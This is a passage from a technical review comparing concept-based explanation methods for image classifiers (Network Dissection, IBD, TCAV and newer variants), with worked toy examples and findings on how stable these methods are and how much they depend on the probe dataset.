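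Position matters because step 2 of the procedure keeps the full activation maps. If all the striped objects in the concept images are on the left, the vector represents "striped on the left". Nicolson and colleagues showed this by splitting the vector into the cells of the grid and calculating its length in each cell. Cells with a length near zero do not affect the TCAV score. They also used the effect deliberately with the class "striped triangles on the left". Scores were high for "striped left" and "triangle left", while scores for the right-side concepts often did not differ from random. This correctly showed that the network's response depended on position.

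Their medical example is a ResNet-50 that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. For clinical concepts such as irregular streaks, the linear classifiers could hardly separate concept images from random ones, with accuracies of 50–65%. Replacing the random images with images that lacked the concept raised accuracy to 60–75%. For features unrelated to disease, such as a ruler or dark corners in the photograph, accuracy was 80–90%. The vectors for medically relevant concepts are therefore the least reliable in this classifier, and a TCAV score does not show this.

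### Why more data may not steady the score

A user who repeats the analysis with new random images may get a TCAV score of 0.7 one time and 0.5 the next. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how much of this variation extra data can remove. They proved for several types of linear classifier that the variance of the concept vector falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. Experiments with images, tables, text and combined image-text models confirmed this.

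The variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling at medium values of $N$. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to images whose sensitivity is at or near zero. However precise the vector becomes, its remaining error still determines the sign of the sensitivity for these images. The signs all depend on the same vector, so they can flip together, and these flips don't average out.

They recommend averaging the scores of $s$ separate runs, which divides the variance by $s$. For a fixed number of random images, several runs of modest size give a steadier TCAV score than one large run. Someone who needs the vector itself, for instance to remove a bias from a network, should instead use all the images at once. Here they recommend the difference between the average activations of the concept images and the random images, which is about 46 times faster to compute than a trained classifier and at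 least comparably stable. More random images can't correct for the choice of concept images. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that different probe datasets can lead to different vectors for the same concept.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, address the cause instead, which is the abrupt jump between counting an image and not counting it. They replace the yes-or-no vote with a gradual one:

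$$\mathrm{TCAV}_\alpha = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x \in X_k} \Phi\big(\alpha\, S_C(x)\big)$$

The cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ rises smoothly from close to 0 for very negative values to close to 1 for very positive ones, and equals 0.5 at zero. The number $\alpha$ sets how steeply it rises, and a very large $\alpha$ produces the ordinary TCAV score. In the last-layer example above, turning the vector by less than four degrees changed the sensitivity from 0.2 to −0.03 and the TCAV score from 1 to 0. With $\alpha = 1$, the smoothed score changes only from 0.58 to 0.49.

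To choose $\alpha$, Schnoor and colleagues assume that the estimated sensitivity of an image varies around its true value with a normal distribution of variance $\sigma^2/N$, where $N$ now counts all the example images. They single out two values:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{N}{s-1}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha^\dagger = \frac{\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}$$

With $\alpha^*$, the expected score is the same as for the average of $s$ TCAV runs, but it needs only one concept vector. With $\alpha^\dagger$, the score is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and no prior preference for either sign. For an image on which the concept has no influence, their formulas give the following values:

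| Method | Possible scores | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV, one run | 0 or 1 | 0.25 |
| TCAV, average of 10 runs | 0, 0.1, … 1 | 0.025 |
| α-TCAV with $\alpha^*$, matching 10 runs | concentrated around 0.5 | 0.016 |
| α-TCAV with $\alpha^\dagger$ | anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.083 |

For a whole class, the method first divides each image's sensitivity by its own standard deviation, because the noise differs from image to image.

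Schnoor and colleagues therefore disagree with Wenkmann and Garreau and advise against splitting the example images over several runs. Their argument is convincing to the extent that the normal distribution is a good approximation, and they support that approximation with the result on the behaviour of concept vectors that Wenkmann and Garreau proved. But averaging several runs is still simpler, because it needs no estimate of the noise.

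Neither solution deals with concepts the model doesn't use. With $\alpha^\dagger$, a score near 1 means that the sign is almost certainly positive, however small the effect. If the colour vector in the bars experiment has a tiny but stable overlap with the prediction, more data will move the score closer to 0 or 1, which makes it reproducible but still just as misleading.

### Erasing concepts to test whether they matter

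Even a correct and stable TCAV score does not show whether the prediction depends on the concept. A class may be slightly sensitive to ten named concepts while an untested eleventh determines the outcome. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* describes a completeness score for this problem. It measures how accurately one can classify images from their concept values alone, from 0 (guessing) to 1 (as accurate as the full network). For example, suppose a network outputs whether an odd number of its inputs are switched on. Completeness is 1 with all the inputs as concepts but falls to 0 if even one is missing, because the missing input can always reverse the answer.

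In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) test the dependence directly by erasing concepts from an image's activations. They search for two kinds of concept set. A set is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when every other concept in the vocabulary is erased, and contrastive if erasing only the set's own concepts changes the prediction. Both kinds must be minimal, meaning that no concept can be dropped from the set without losing that property. In their examples, "harbour" alone was sufficient for some images of ships, and "forest" for some images of deer.

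The concept vectors come from CLIP's text encoder, so no concept images are needed, and a linear map translates between CLIP's activation space and the classifier's. One of the three erasure methods makes the smallest change to the activations that brings the erased concept to zero without changing the value of any other concept. In the three-unit example, the image's activations are (2, 1, 3), and both "bed" = (1, 0, 0) and "window" = (0.6, 0.8, 0) have the value 2. Erasing "bed" changes the activations to (0, 2.5, 3). The value for "window" is still 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, and the bedroom score falls from 11 to 8. If another class now scores higher than bedroom, "bed" forms a contrastive set by itself.

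The 3-point drop equals the contribution that IBD assigned to "bed". The two values match because, when the last layer is linear and both methods use the same complete list of concepts, erasing a concept in this way removes its term from IBD's sum. IBD gives the size of the contribution, while erasure shows whether the model still makes the same prediction without the concept. Both methods share a weakness. To keep "window" constant, the erasure raised the second unit from 1 to 2.5, and there may be no real photograph without a bed that produces such activations.

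Canizales and colleagues applied their method to CLIP, ResNet-18 and VGG19 classifiers for everyday objects and satellite images, with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. A single image could have hundreds of valid explanations, but for a group of images with the same prediction, ten or fewer explanations usually covered every image. Explanations with one or two concepts covered more images than longer ones.

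Checking every combination of concepts would take far too long, so the method assumes that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. The researchers present evidence for this assumption, but it could fail for concepts that count against the class. If bathtubs lower the bedroom score, for example, restoring "bathtub" may well change the prediction. Erasure shows that the concept directions affect the prediction, but it doesn't show that their names are right. Some of the most widely shared explanations have implausible names. "Fairy" and "coal" appeared for satellite images of cropland, and one set for ships combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage".

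## How do the three explanations of the same classifier differ?

The three-unit bedroom classifier used above is small enough to explain by hand with all three methods. Its weights for "bedroom" are (3, 2, 1), and a photograph with activations (2, 1, 3) scores 11. IBD and TCAV both use the concept vectors (1, 0, 0) for "bed" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "window". Suppose Network Dissection labels unit 1 "bed" and unit 2 "window" and finds no label for unit 3.

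| Explanation | "bed" | "window" | Without a name | Leading concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit labels (points of the class score) | 6 | 2 | 3 | bed |
| IBD (points of the class score) | 3 | 5 | 3 | window |
| TCAV (share of images) | 1 | 1 | – | tie |

All three rows are correct. The rankings differ because the methods use different directions in activation space, and because TCAV does not measure the size of an effect.

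### Why the rankings differ

The unit explanation multiplies each unit's weight by its activation and credits the whole result to the unit's label. Unit 1 contributes 3 × 2 = 6 points, which all go to "bed". In IBD, the "window" vector also contains some of unit 1, so the two concepts share that unit's points:

| | "bed" | "window" | Residual | Total for the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
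| Unit 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| IBD contribution | 3 | 5 | 3 | 11 |

Compared with the unit explanation, IBD moves three points from "bed" to "window". This is an improvement if windows do activate unit 1. For example, a photograph with a window but no bed might have activations (0.6, 0.8, 0). The unit explanation gives "bed" 1.8 points and "window" 1.6, so it ranks the absent concept first. IBD ranks them correctly, with 2.5 points for "window" and 0.9 for "bed". "Bed" still gets some points because the two concepts' vectors overlap.

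TCAV multiplies the class weights by the concept vectors, which gives sensitivities of 3 for "bed" and 3.4 for "window". Both are positive, so both concepts score 1. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that accounts for the size of the sensitivities. The smoothed score from Schnoor and colleagues does so, but with $\alpha = 1$ it still gives nearly equal values, 0.9987 and 0.9997.

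The sensitivities also differ from IBD's coefficients, which are 1.5 for "bed" and 2.5 for "window". A step of length 1 in the direction of "bed" also raises the value for "window" by 0.6, and the sensitivity includes this side effect:

$$3 = 1.5 + 0.6 \times 2.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 3.4 = 2.5 + 0.6 \times 1.5.$$

If the two vectors were at right angles, the sensitivities and coefficients would be equal. When vectors overlap, TCAV can give a high score to a concept that IBD leaves out. Suppose "curtain" has the vector (0.28, 0.96, 0). Its sensitivity is about 2.8, so its TCAV score is 1. IBD would not list it, because "bed" and "window" already account for everything "curtain" could explain. A concept's absence from an IBD list therefore doesn't mean the class score is insensitive to it.

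Granularity is not the main reason the three methods disagree, because they still rank the concepts differently when all are compared at the class level, without the photograph. The unit weights are then 3 for "bed" and 2 for "window", the IBD coefficients are 1.5 and 2.5, and the sensitivities are 3 and 3.4.

The rule for measuring a contribution doesn't explain the difference either, at least in the last layer. One can measure a concept's contribution by adding the concept to an empty representation, removing it from the full one, or multiplying its amount by the gradient. In IBD's split of the toy classifier, all three rules give "bed" 3 points. Kůr and colleagues proved that the rules agree when the class score is a linear function of the concept values. When they tested four linear methods for finding concepts on a ResNet-50, the contributions added up to the reconstructed score, apart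 from rounding errors. In earlier layers, where the rest of the network is not linear, the rules can disagree.

### CAM and unit explanations as extreme cases of IBD

CAM and unit explanations are extreme cases of IBD because its formulas work for any directions $q_i$ of length 1, including ones that don't represent a concept. The heatmap for each direction is still $M_i(x,y) = \beta_i\, q_i \cdot A(x,y)$.

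For CAM, there is only one direction, that of the class vector itself. With $q_1 = w_k / \lVert w_k \rVert$ and $\beta_1 = \lVert w_k \rVert$, the residual is zero and the only heatmap is

$$M_1(x,y) = w_k \cdot A(x,y),$$

which is the CAM heatmap. In the toy classifier, it accounts for all 11 points, but the only name for its direction is "bedroom", the class that it should explain.

For a unit explanation, there are as many directions as units. Each $q_i$ is the vector $e_i$, which has a 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. The coefficients are then the class weights themselves, the residual is again zero, and the heatmaps are

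$$M_i(x,y) = w_{k,i}\, A_i(x,y).$$

These are the units' activation maps, each multiplied by that unit's weight, and their averages are the 6, 2 and 3 points from the example. The unit explanation fits the formula but violates IBD's rule against negative coefficients, since many class weights are negative.

A CAM or unit explanation can be incomplete even when its residual is zero, because CAM names no concepts and some units have no label. IBD chooses different concepts for each class, whereas a unit explanation uses the same directions for "living room" and "airport". Zhou and colleagues consider class-specific concepts important because a pillow helps to explain a living room but not an airport.

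TCAV doesn't belong to this family, because it doesn't divide a class score into parts. Its scores for ten concepts could all be 1, and adding them up would be meaningless. But there is a simple connection if all the concept vectors are at right angles. IBD's contribution is then

$$\beta_i\,(q_i \cdot a) = (w_k \cdot q_i)\,(q_i \cdot a),$$

or TCAV's sensitivity multiplied by the amount of the concept in the image. TCAV keeps only the sign of the first factor and ignores the second.

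### Trading faithfulness for understandability

Researchers make several choices when they design an explanation, including which directions to use. *UFO* (Understandability and Faithfulness Objectives; Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes concept-based explanations as a sequence of two functions. The first converts the network's activations into concept values, and the second uses these values to approximate the network's output.

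Faithfulness is how closely the imitation has to match the network. The strictest version requires it to match all class scores for every possible image, but nobody can compute this in practice. A weaker version requires it to match all class scores for the images in the probe dataset, and the weakest requires it to match only the predicted class. Understandability depends on the number of concepts, the complexity of the two functions and the form of the concept values. A value can be "present" or "absent", a probability such as 0.74, or any number.

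In this framework, Network Dissection and TCAV use only the first function, because they link units or directions to concepts without imitating the output. IBD uses both functions and falls in the middle on both scales, with probabilities as concept values and all class scores as the target. This classification is only approximate, because TCAV uses the class score to calculate sensitivities, and IBD's contributions come from raw values, not probabilities. *UFO* also describes IBD's concept vectors as perpendicular, which they often aren't.

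The researchers tested the trade-off on a ResNet-18 scene classifier, using the ADE images and at most 16 or 32 concepts. They measured the average distance between the imitated scores and the real ones. When the imitation had to match all class scores, replacing "present or absent" with unrestricted numbers reduced the distance from 4.20 to 0.93 for a version with two classes, from 2.95 to 1.26 with 16 classes, and from 4.12 to 2.20 for 20 of the original scene classes. Explanations that were harder to read usually imitated the network better, but with two classes, probabilities gave a distance of 6.79, which was worse than the simpler "present or absent".

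The settings also determined which concepts appeared in the explanation. These are the three most important concepts for "bedroom" under four of the six settings:

| Concept values | Matching all class scores | Matching only the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| present or absent | bed, building, pillow | cap, buffet, saucepan |
| any number | wardrobe, pitcher, flag | clock, lamp, wardrobe |

The first list is easy to understand because "building" counted against "bedroom", but a saucepan is harder to connect with a bedroom. Across all pairs of settings, the lists of the ten most important concepts typically shared only one concept, or two in the two-class version. All these explanations describe the same type of network with the same images, so the concepts listed for a class depend a lot on how the researchers obtained them.

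Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared their lists with IBD's. For "bedroom", IBD's list contained "headboard", "pillow" and "eiderdown", among others, while their closest equivalent contained "grandstand", "coffee maker" and "doorframe". They attribute the difference to IBD's ban on negative coefficients. Their method had also already excluded rare concepts and those that correlate strongly with others, which may have contributed to the difference by removing some typical bedroom objects. IBD's list looks more sensible, but it may not describe the network more accurately.

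Unit labels changed much less. The researchers repeated the labelling for the ten units with the highest IoU, using a different measure of agreement. Eight units kept their label, and for the other two the original label came second. These ten units had the clearest labels, so the result may not hold for the rest of the layer.

### The three methods side by side

The methods need different inputs and answer different questions:

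| | Unit label (Network Dissection) | Named heatmaps (IBD) | Class-level concept score (TCAV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | one unit, over the whole probe dataset | one prediction and the regions of its image | one class, over many images |
| Question | What does this unit respond to most strongly? | Which objects and parts support this prediction, and where? | For what share of the images would a little more of this concept raise the class score? |
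| Input | images with pixel labels | images with pixel labels, a trained detector for each concept, and the image to explain | example images of the concept, random images, and images of the class |
| Clarity: what the user reads | one concept name, but for hundreds of units | several names with maps and percentages | one number for each concept |
| Specific to a concept? | only if the unit responds to nothing else | only if the concept vectors hardly overlap | only if the example images have nothing else in common |
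| Specific to a place? | yes, with the unit's activation map | yes | no |
| Specific to a class? | no | yes | yes |
| What remains open | which classes depend on the unit | everything outside the dictionary | where the concept is and how large its effect is |

TCAV users can test concepts that no dataset contains, but they first have to suspect that a concept matters. IBD doesn't require this because it searches its own dictionary of concepts. Network Dissection doesn't require it either, but someone who wants to explain a prediction still has to find out which of the labelled units matter.

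Researchers can extend a method to a level of explanation it lacks. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) adds a heatmap and a contribution for a single image to TCAV, and averages the contributions over many images to describe the class. It averages the concept vector over all positions, so the concept's location in the example images no longer matters. The heatmap shows where the network detected the concept. It is the same for every class, and only the contribution depends on the class. Unlike an IBD heatmap, the heatmap therefore doesn't show where the concept supported a particular prediction.

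Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) combine several levels of explanation in *ConceptExplainer*, an interactive tool for people without AI expertise. They argue that a global explanation alone can mislead because it summarises many individual cases. For example, comparing classes might show that a network associates both Samoyeds and white wolves with white fur. But to find out why it mistook a particular Samoyed for a wolf, the user would still need the explanation for that photograph, where a snowy background may have mattered more.

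### Is a finer explanation more specific?

A unit label isn't always the most specific explanation, even though a unit is much smaller than a class. Some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated concepts. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) report that unit 1660 in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers.

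A unit that matters to two classes may simply detect something they share, such as fur in two dog breeds. To check for this, the researchers calculated how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to unit 1660 for each class, then compared the two lists of contributions using cosine similarity. A value of 1 means that the contributions have the same proportions. Clocks and cauliflowers had a similarity of 0.47, just below the researchers' cut-off of 0.5, so they activate unit 1660 through fairly different inputs.

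Hesse and colleagues then split the unit into two copies. They removed the connections that mainly served cauliflowers from one copy and those that mainly served clocks from the other. Both copies kept the connections useful for both classes, so a third unit subtracts the duplicates to keep the network's output the same. They did this for every unit in the layer that fell below the cut-off. On images of its own class, each new unit's activation averaged 114% or 125% of the original. On images of the other class, the averages were −9% and −21%.

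The split shows that one can separate the concepts in these units. If Network Dissection labelled the original unit 1660 "digital clock", the explanation for a photograph of a cauliflower would include a clock. A TCAV score for "clock face" covers a whole class, but it can be more specific about the concept. Hesse and colleagues' procedure finds only units whose concepts belong to different classes, so it would miss a unit that mixes two concepts within one class.

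Concept vectors can also mix concepts. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) points out that a network may represent nearby and distant cars differently, so a single vector for "car" fits neither well. The network's representations of cars and trucks may also overlap, in which case no boundary in activation space separates them completely.

Precise locations don't solve this problem when two concepts occupy the same place. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) demonstrate this in *Right for the Right Concept* with Color-MNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits. Each digit has its own colour in the training images, but not in the test images. A simple network classified 100% of the training images correctly but only 23% of the test images, so it had mostly learned the colours. It classified a zero as a nine because the zero had the colour of the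 nines in the training images. The Grad-CAM heatmap covered the zero, which is the right object, but didn't show that the network had used its colour rather than its shape.

Separate heatmaps for "colour" and "shape" could look the same. Suppose that the activations in each cell of the digit differ only in strength, so that $A(x,y) = m(x,y)\,u$, where $u$ is a fixed vector and $m(x,y)$ is the strength. The heatmap of every concept is then

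$$M_i(x,y) = \beta_i\,(q_i \cdot u)\,m(x,y).$$

Only the factor in front of $m(x,y)$ depends on the concept, so all the maps highlight the same cells in the same proportions. Information about which concept the network used therefore has to come from the percentages. But IBD's original dictionary has no colours, so the influence of colour would end up in the residual or be attributed to an object or part.

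Stammer and colleagues propose a different kind of network for such cases. It describes each object by its shape, size, material and colour, and then classifies the scene from these descriptions. An explanation can then list "gray" and "cube" separately, even though both belong to the same object. For an existing classifier, TCAV can test a colour with example images, although colours that the network doesn't need can also get significant scores. A more direct test is to change the colour of the zero and check whether the network still classifies it as a nine.

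## How much do the explanations depend on the images that define the concepts?

Unit labels, named heatmaps and TCAV scores depend on both the classifier they describe and the probe dataset that supplies the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured the effect of the probe dataset by explaining one ResNet-18 scene classifier with two datasets, ADE20K (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). Both belong to Broden and have labels for objects and parts.

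### One classifier explained with two datasets

With Network Dissection, 123 units passed the IoU cut-off of 0.04 on both datasets. The main text counts 60 units with very different labels, while the appendix, which lists every unit, counts 69. These are five of the 123:

| Unit | ADE20K label (IoU) | Pascal label (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 386 | autobus (0.067) | bus (0.200) |
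| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV monitor (0.086) |

The first two units have nearly the same label in both datasets. "Tent" barely passes the cut-off, so a careful user might not have trusted it. But "pool table" for unit 446 has the third-highest IoU of all the ADE20K labels, and the unit still has a different label in Pascal.

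Some of these units could be polysemantic and respond to both concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues rule this out as the main explanation because both labels passed the cut-off on the same dataset for only 7 of the 69 units. But their check can miss polysemantic units. For 18 of the units, they searched ADE20K for "bus", "airplane" or "train", but ADE20K calls these "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train". All 18 scores are exactly 0, presumably because the names don't match. The check can also miss rare concepts. A unit is active on about 0.5% of the pixels, so a concept that covers less than 0.02% of them can't reach an IoU of 0.04, even if the unit responds to every example. Unit 239 may therefore respond to both pool tables and horses, even though each dataset gave it only one of these labels.

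For TCAV, the researchers trained vectors for 32 common concepts on ADE20K and again on Pascal. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 92.0% on ADE20K and 88.1% on Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.087. (The main text gives 0.078, which is the median.) Similarities ranged from −0.024 for "rock" to 0.267 for "ceiling". A similarity of 0.087 corresponds to an angle of 85 degrees, about the same as the average angle between IBD's vectors for different concepts in a ResNet-18.

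Two different vectors can both detect a concept if several units respond to it. Suppose two units respond to chairs. In one dataset, the second unit also responds to many other things, so the linear classifier uses only the first, and its vector is (1, 0). In the other dataset, the first unit responds to many other things, and the vector is (0, 1). If the class weights are (2, −1), the sensitivity is 2 with the first vector and −1 with the second, so the TCAV score drops from 1 to 0.

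Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors but not the scores, so it isn't clear how often this happens. Some of the difference may also come from ordinary variation in training. Comparing vectors from two random halves of ADE20K would show how much.

They also explained whole classes with the simple method behind the bedroom example at the start, which predicts the classifier's output from the concept labels of each image. These are the most important concepts for three of the ten classes they chose at random:

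| Class | With ADE20K | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |

The two lists share exactly one name in eight of the ten classes and none in the other two. This is partly because the datasets have different vocabularies and different kinds of photographs. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but 0.5% of those in ADE20K. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room.

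The researchers did not repeat IBD with both datasets. Since IBD also learns its concept vectors from labelled images, it probably has the same problem.

### Are the concepts harder to learn than the classes?

Explaining the prediction "bedroom" by the concept "bed" suggests that the network first recognises the bed and then uses it to recognise the bedroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is implausible if beds are harder to learn than bedrooms. To test this, they trained a linear classifier for each concept that had more than ten examples, using the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They then compared how well these classifiers recognised their concepts with how well the scene classifier recognised its own classes.

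Their measure is normalised average precision. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and average precision summarises it over all possible detection thresholds. Precision depends on how common a concept is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Here the detector finds a share $R$ of the images with the concept and wrongly flags a share $F$ of the images without it, and $\pi$ is the share of all images that contain the concept. Normalising sets $\pi$ to 1/365 for every concept, so that common and rare concepts are comparable.

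This makes the scores look low. A detector that finds 80% of chairs and wrongly flags 5% of the other images has a precision of 76% if 16.7% of the images contain chairs, as in ADE20K. With $\pi$ = 1/365, its precision is 4%.

The median score was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. Guessing would score about 0.3%. For CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species with labels for properties such as bill shape, the medians were 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

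A class might still be explained by the few concepts that are easy to learn, so the researchers checked the five main concepts in IBD's explanations of ten random classes. Three of the classes show the range of results:

| Class (score in %) | IBD's five main concepts (score in %) |
|---|---|
| bathroom (43.3) | toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1), screen door (9.6) |
| art gallery (27.4) | binder (42.6), drawing (10.8), painting (10.5), frame (2.5), sculpture (0.7) |
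| indoor store (20.4) | shanties (72.5), patty (18.5), bookcase (13.5), shelf (4.2), cup (1.3) |

Of the 50 concepts, 36 are harder to learn than their class, including all five for "bathroom" and at least one for each of the other nine classes.

### Does a hard concept count against the explanation?

The concept test used features from a different network. This is less of a concern because Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried features from a Places365 network and found no significant difference.

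The comparison is still uneven. Training adjusted all the scene classifier's layers to the 365 classes, using more than a million photographs, whereas the concept classifiers used fixed features and sometimes only about ten examples. A low score may therefore result from too few examples rather than from the network being unable to detect the concept.

A class can also be easier to recognise than any of the objects that identify it. Suppose five objects appear in every bathroom and nowhere else, and a network detects each one correctly only 70% of the time, with independent errors. If the network decides whether a room is a bathroom by a majority vote over the five, it will be right 84% of the time, even though it relies entirely on those objects.

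The bird experiment contains a real example of this kind. The species scores come from a concept bottleneck model, a network designed to predict the named concepts first and then calculate the class from them. Yet in the test, the concepts scored as much harder to learn than the species. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, trained such a model on expert labels for 112 bird concepts. It reached a concept AUC of 0.91, so a network can learn these concepts well when trained on them.

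A low score is weak evidence that a network doesn't use a concept, but better evidence that the concept's vector is misnamed. If a linear classifier can hardly find bathtubs, its "bathtub" vector may instead represent something that often appears with them, such as white tiles. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider learnability necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

### Remedies that still need labelled images

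Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the training data, concepts that are easier to learn than the class, and fewer than 32 concepts per explanation. They based that limit on their study with human participants.

To measure how closely a probe dataset resembles the training data, they retrained the classifier's last layer on the probe images to reproduce the classifier's own predictions. The new layer agreed with the original on 75.7% of images for ADE20K and 63.7% for Pascal. Recovering the original layer would give 100% agreement, so the gap shows how much about the classifier can't be learned from the probe images, even with all 512 units as inputs. For the bird classifier, whose probe images came from the same dataset as its training images, agreement was 89.3%.

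Few datasets have concept labels, so often none is suitable. The learnability rule can also make explanations worse. For the art gallery, it would remove "painting" and "sculpture" and keep only "binder". For the store, it would remove "shelf" and keep "shanties". The rule might work better as a warning about individual names than as a filter.

### What changes with an open vocabulary?

Open-vocabulary methods accept any concept that a user can put into words. They reduce the dependence on hand-labelled images, but the explanation then depends on the models that propose the names and locate each concept.

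The benefit is clearest for specialised classifiers. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin build the logical formulas of Compositional Explanations without human labels, using a segmentation model that can mark any named object in an image. They tested this on 2,048 units of a bird classifier. With ADE20K's human labels, the concepts with the best overlap included "pool table", which is irrelevant to the task. The average IoU for the strongest activations was 0.052 with ADE20K and 0.077 with bird photographs and a list of bird concepts. The method therefore makes it possible to follow the first recommendation and use images like those the classifier was trained on.

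La Rosa and Gilpin also tested how much the segmentation model matters. For a scene classifier, they kept the ADE20K images and concept names but replaced the human masks with ones from the segmentation model. The two sets of explanations shared 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of their labels, from the weakest to the strongest of five activation ranges. Changing only the masks therefore changed almost half the labels for the strongest activations.

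Some label changes are harmless, such as "CD player" becoming "video player". Others are errors, as when the model labels vertical tanks as arcade machines. The model's masks still gave a slightly higher IoU for the strongest activations, 0.079 against 0.070, so a better fit doesn't guarantee a more accurate name. Five different segmentation models gave similar average scores on ADE20K, but they may have given different labels.

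Users can also add missing concepts, but someone first has to notice what is missing. One unit seemed to respond to shop windows, for which ADE20K has no label, and adding suitable concepts improved the fit.

A longer list of names can make labels less stable. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) drew 100 random resamples of a probe dataset and used each one to label the units of a ResNet-50. Network Dissection's labels varied less than those of CLIP-Dissect, an open-vocabulary method. CLIP-Dissect also chose abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". The researchers suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses the location of each concept.

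They also derived a limit on how far the measured fit can differ from the true fit. If accuracy is the measure of fit, the difference for all $|C|$ concepts on the list is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of probe images. With $\delta = 0.05$, going from 1,200 concepts to 15,000 raises this limit by only 11%. The bigger problem is that a long list contains many similar names with almost equal scores, so even a small error can change which one wins. The formula also assumes that the probe images are a random sample from the population of interest. It therefore offers no protection against a switch from ADE20K to Pascal.

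### Who writes the list, and who checks the images?

Many recent methods, including LAD by Akash and colleagues, get their concepts from a language model. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) combines concepts for the class with concepts that a vision-language model generates for each image. Two bedroom photographs can then get different explanations partly because their concept lists differ.

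Shi, Yan and colleagues tested how repeatable such lists are in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). They ran the same procedure five times for the 100 classes of the dataset CIFAR-100, using the older language model GPT-3.5. They counted two concepts as shared if their meanings were similar enough, then divided the number of shared concepts by the number of distinct concepts in both lists. This ratio averaged 0.48, so if two lists are equally long, about a third of the concepts on each have no counterpart on the other. Saving one list makes the explanation repeatable, but the choice of that list is still partly random.

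A second model often labels which images contain each concept. Debole and colleagues compared the labels from three such models with reference labels. In the table, precision is the share of a model's positive labels that are correct, and recall is the share of images containing a concept that the model labels as containing it. Both are averaged over concepts.

| Labelling model | Birds: precision / recall | Faces: precision / recall | Synthetic shapes: precision / recall |
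|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

Grounding DINO labels birds almost as well as the experts but does badly on computer-generated shapes. The concepts in that dataset are simple colours and shapes, which the models almost certainly learned in training. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models fail because the pictures look unlike their training data. If so, the mismatch between datasets now affects the labelling model instead of the classifier's probe images. The models in this test are small by current standards, and larger ones may do better.

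Relations between objects cause a different kind of error. Shi and colleagues paired correct descriptions, such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee", with false ones that mention the same objects, such as "dog resting beside a frisbee". The object detector OWLv2 accepted 97% of the false descriptions, and GPT-4o accepted 19%. GPT-4o had helped write the descriptions, which may have given it an advantage.

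Even a good detector can find only the concepts it is told to check for. To save time, Shi and colleagues' original procedure checks each image only for the concepts listed for its class and records all others as absent. When people reviewed a sample of unchecked concepts to which the trained model had responded strongly, 72.9% were visible in the image. The researchers therefore recommend treating unchecked concepts as unknown.

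## Which explanations do people find clearer?

Two experiments in the IBD paper come closest to directly comparing unit labels and named heatmaps. Zhou and colleagues asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to judge explanations of scene predictions by AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

### IBD against unit labels and plain heatmaps

In the first experiment, raters saw one prediction with two explanations, attributed to "Robot A" and "Robot B". Both robots were the same network, but one explanation came from IBD and the other from Network Dissection, CAM or Grad-CAM. Raters judged on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable and commented on the difference.

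Every explanation contained up to four copies of the photograph, each with the top 20% of one heatmap's pixels highlighted, and a concept name if the method supplied one. For Network Dissection, the researchers showed the units that added most to the class score, with their labels. CAM and Grad-CAM each supplied a single map without a name.

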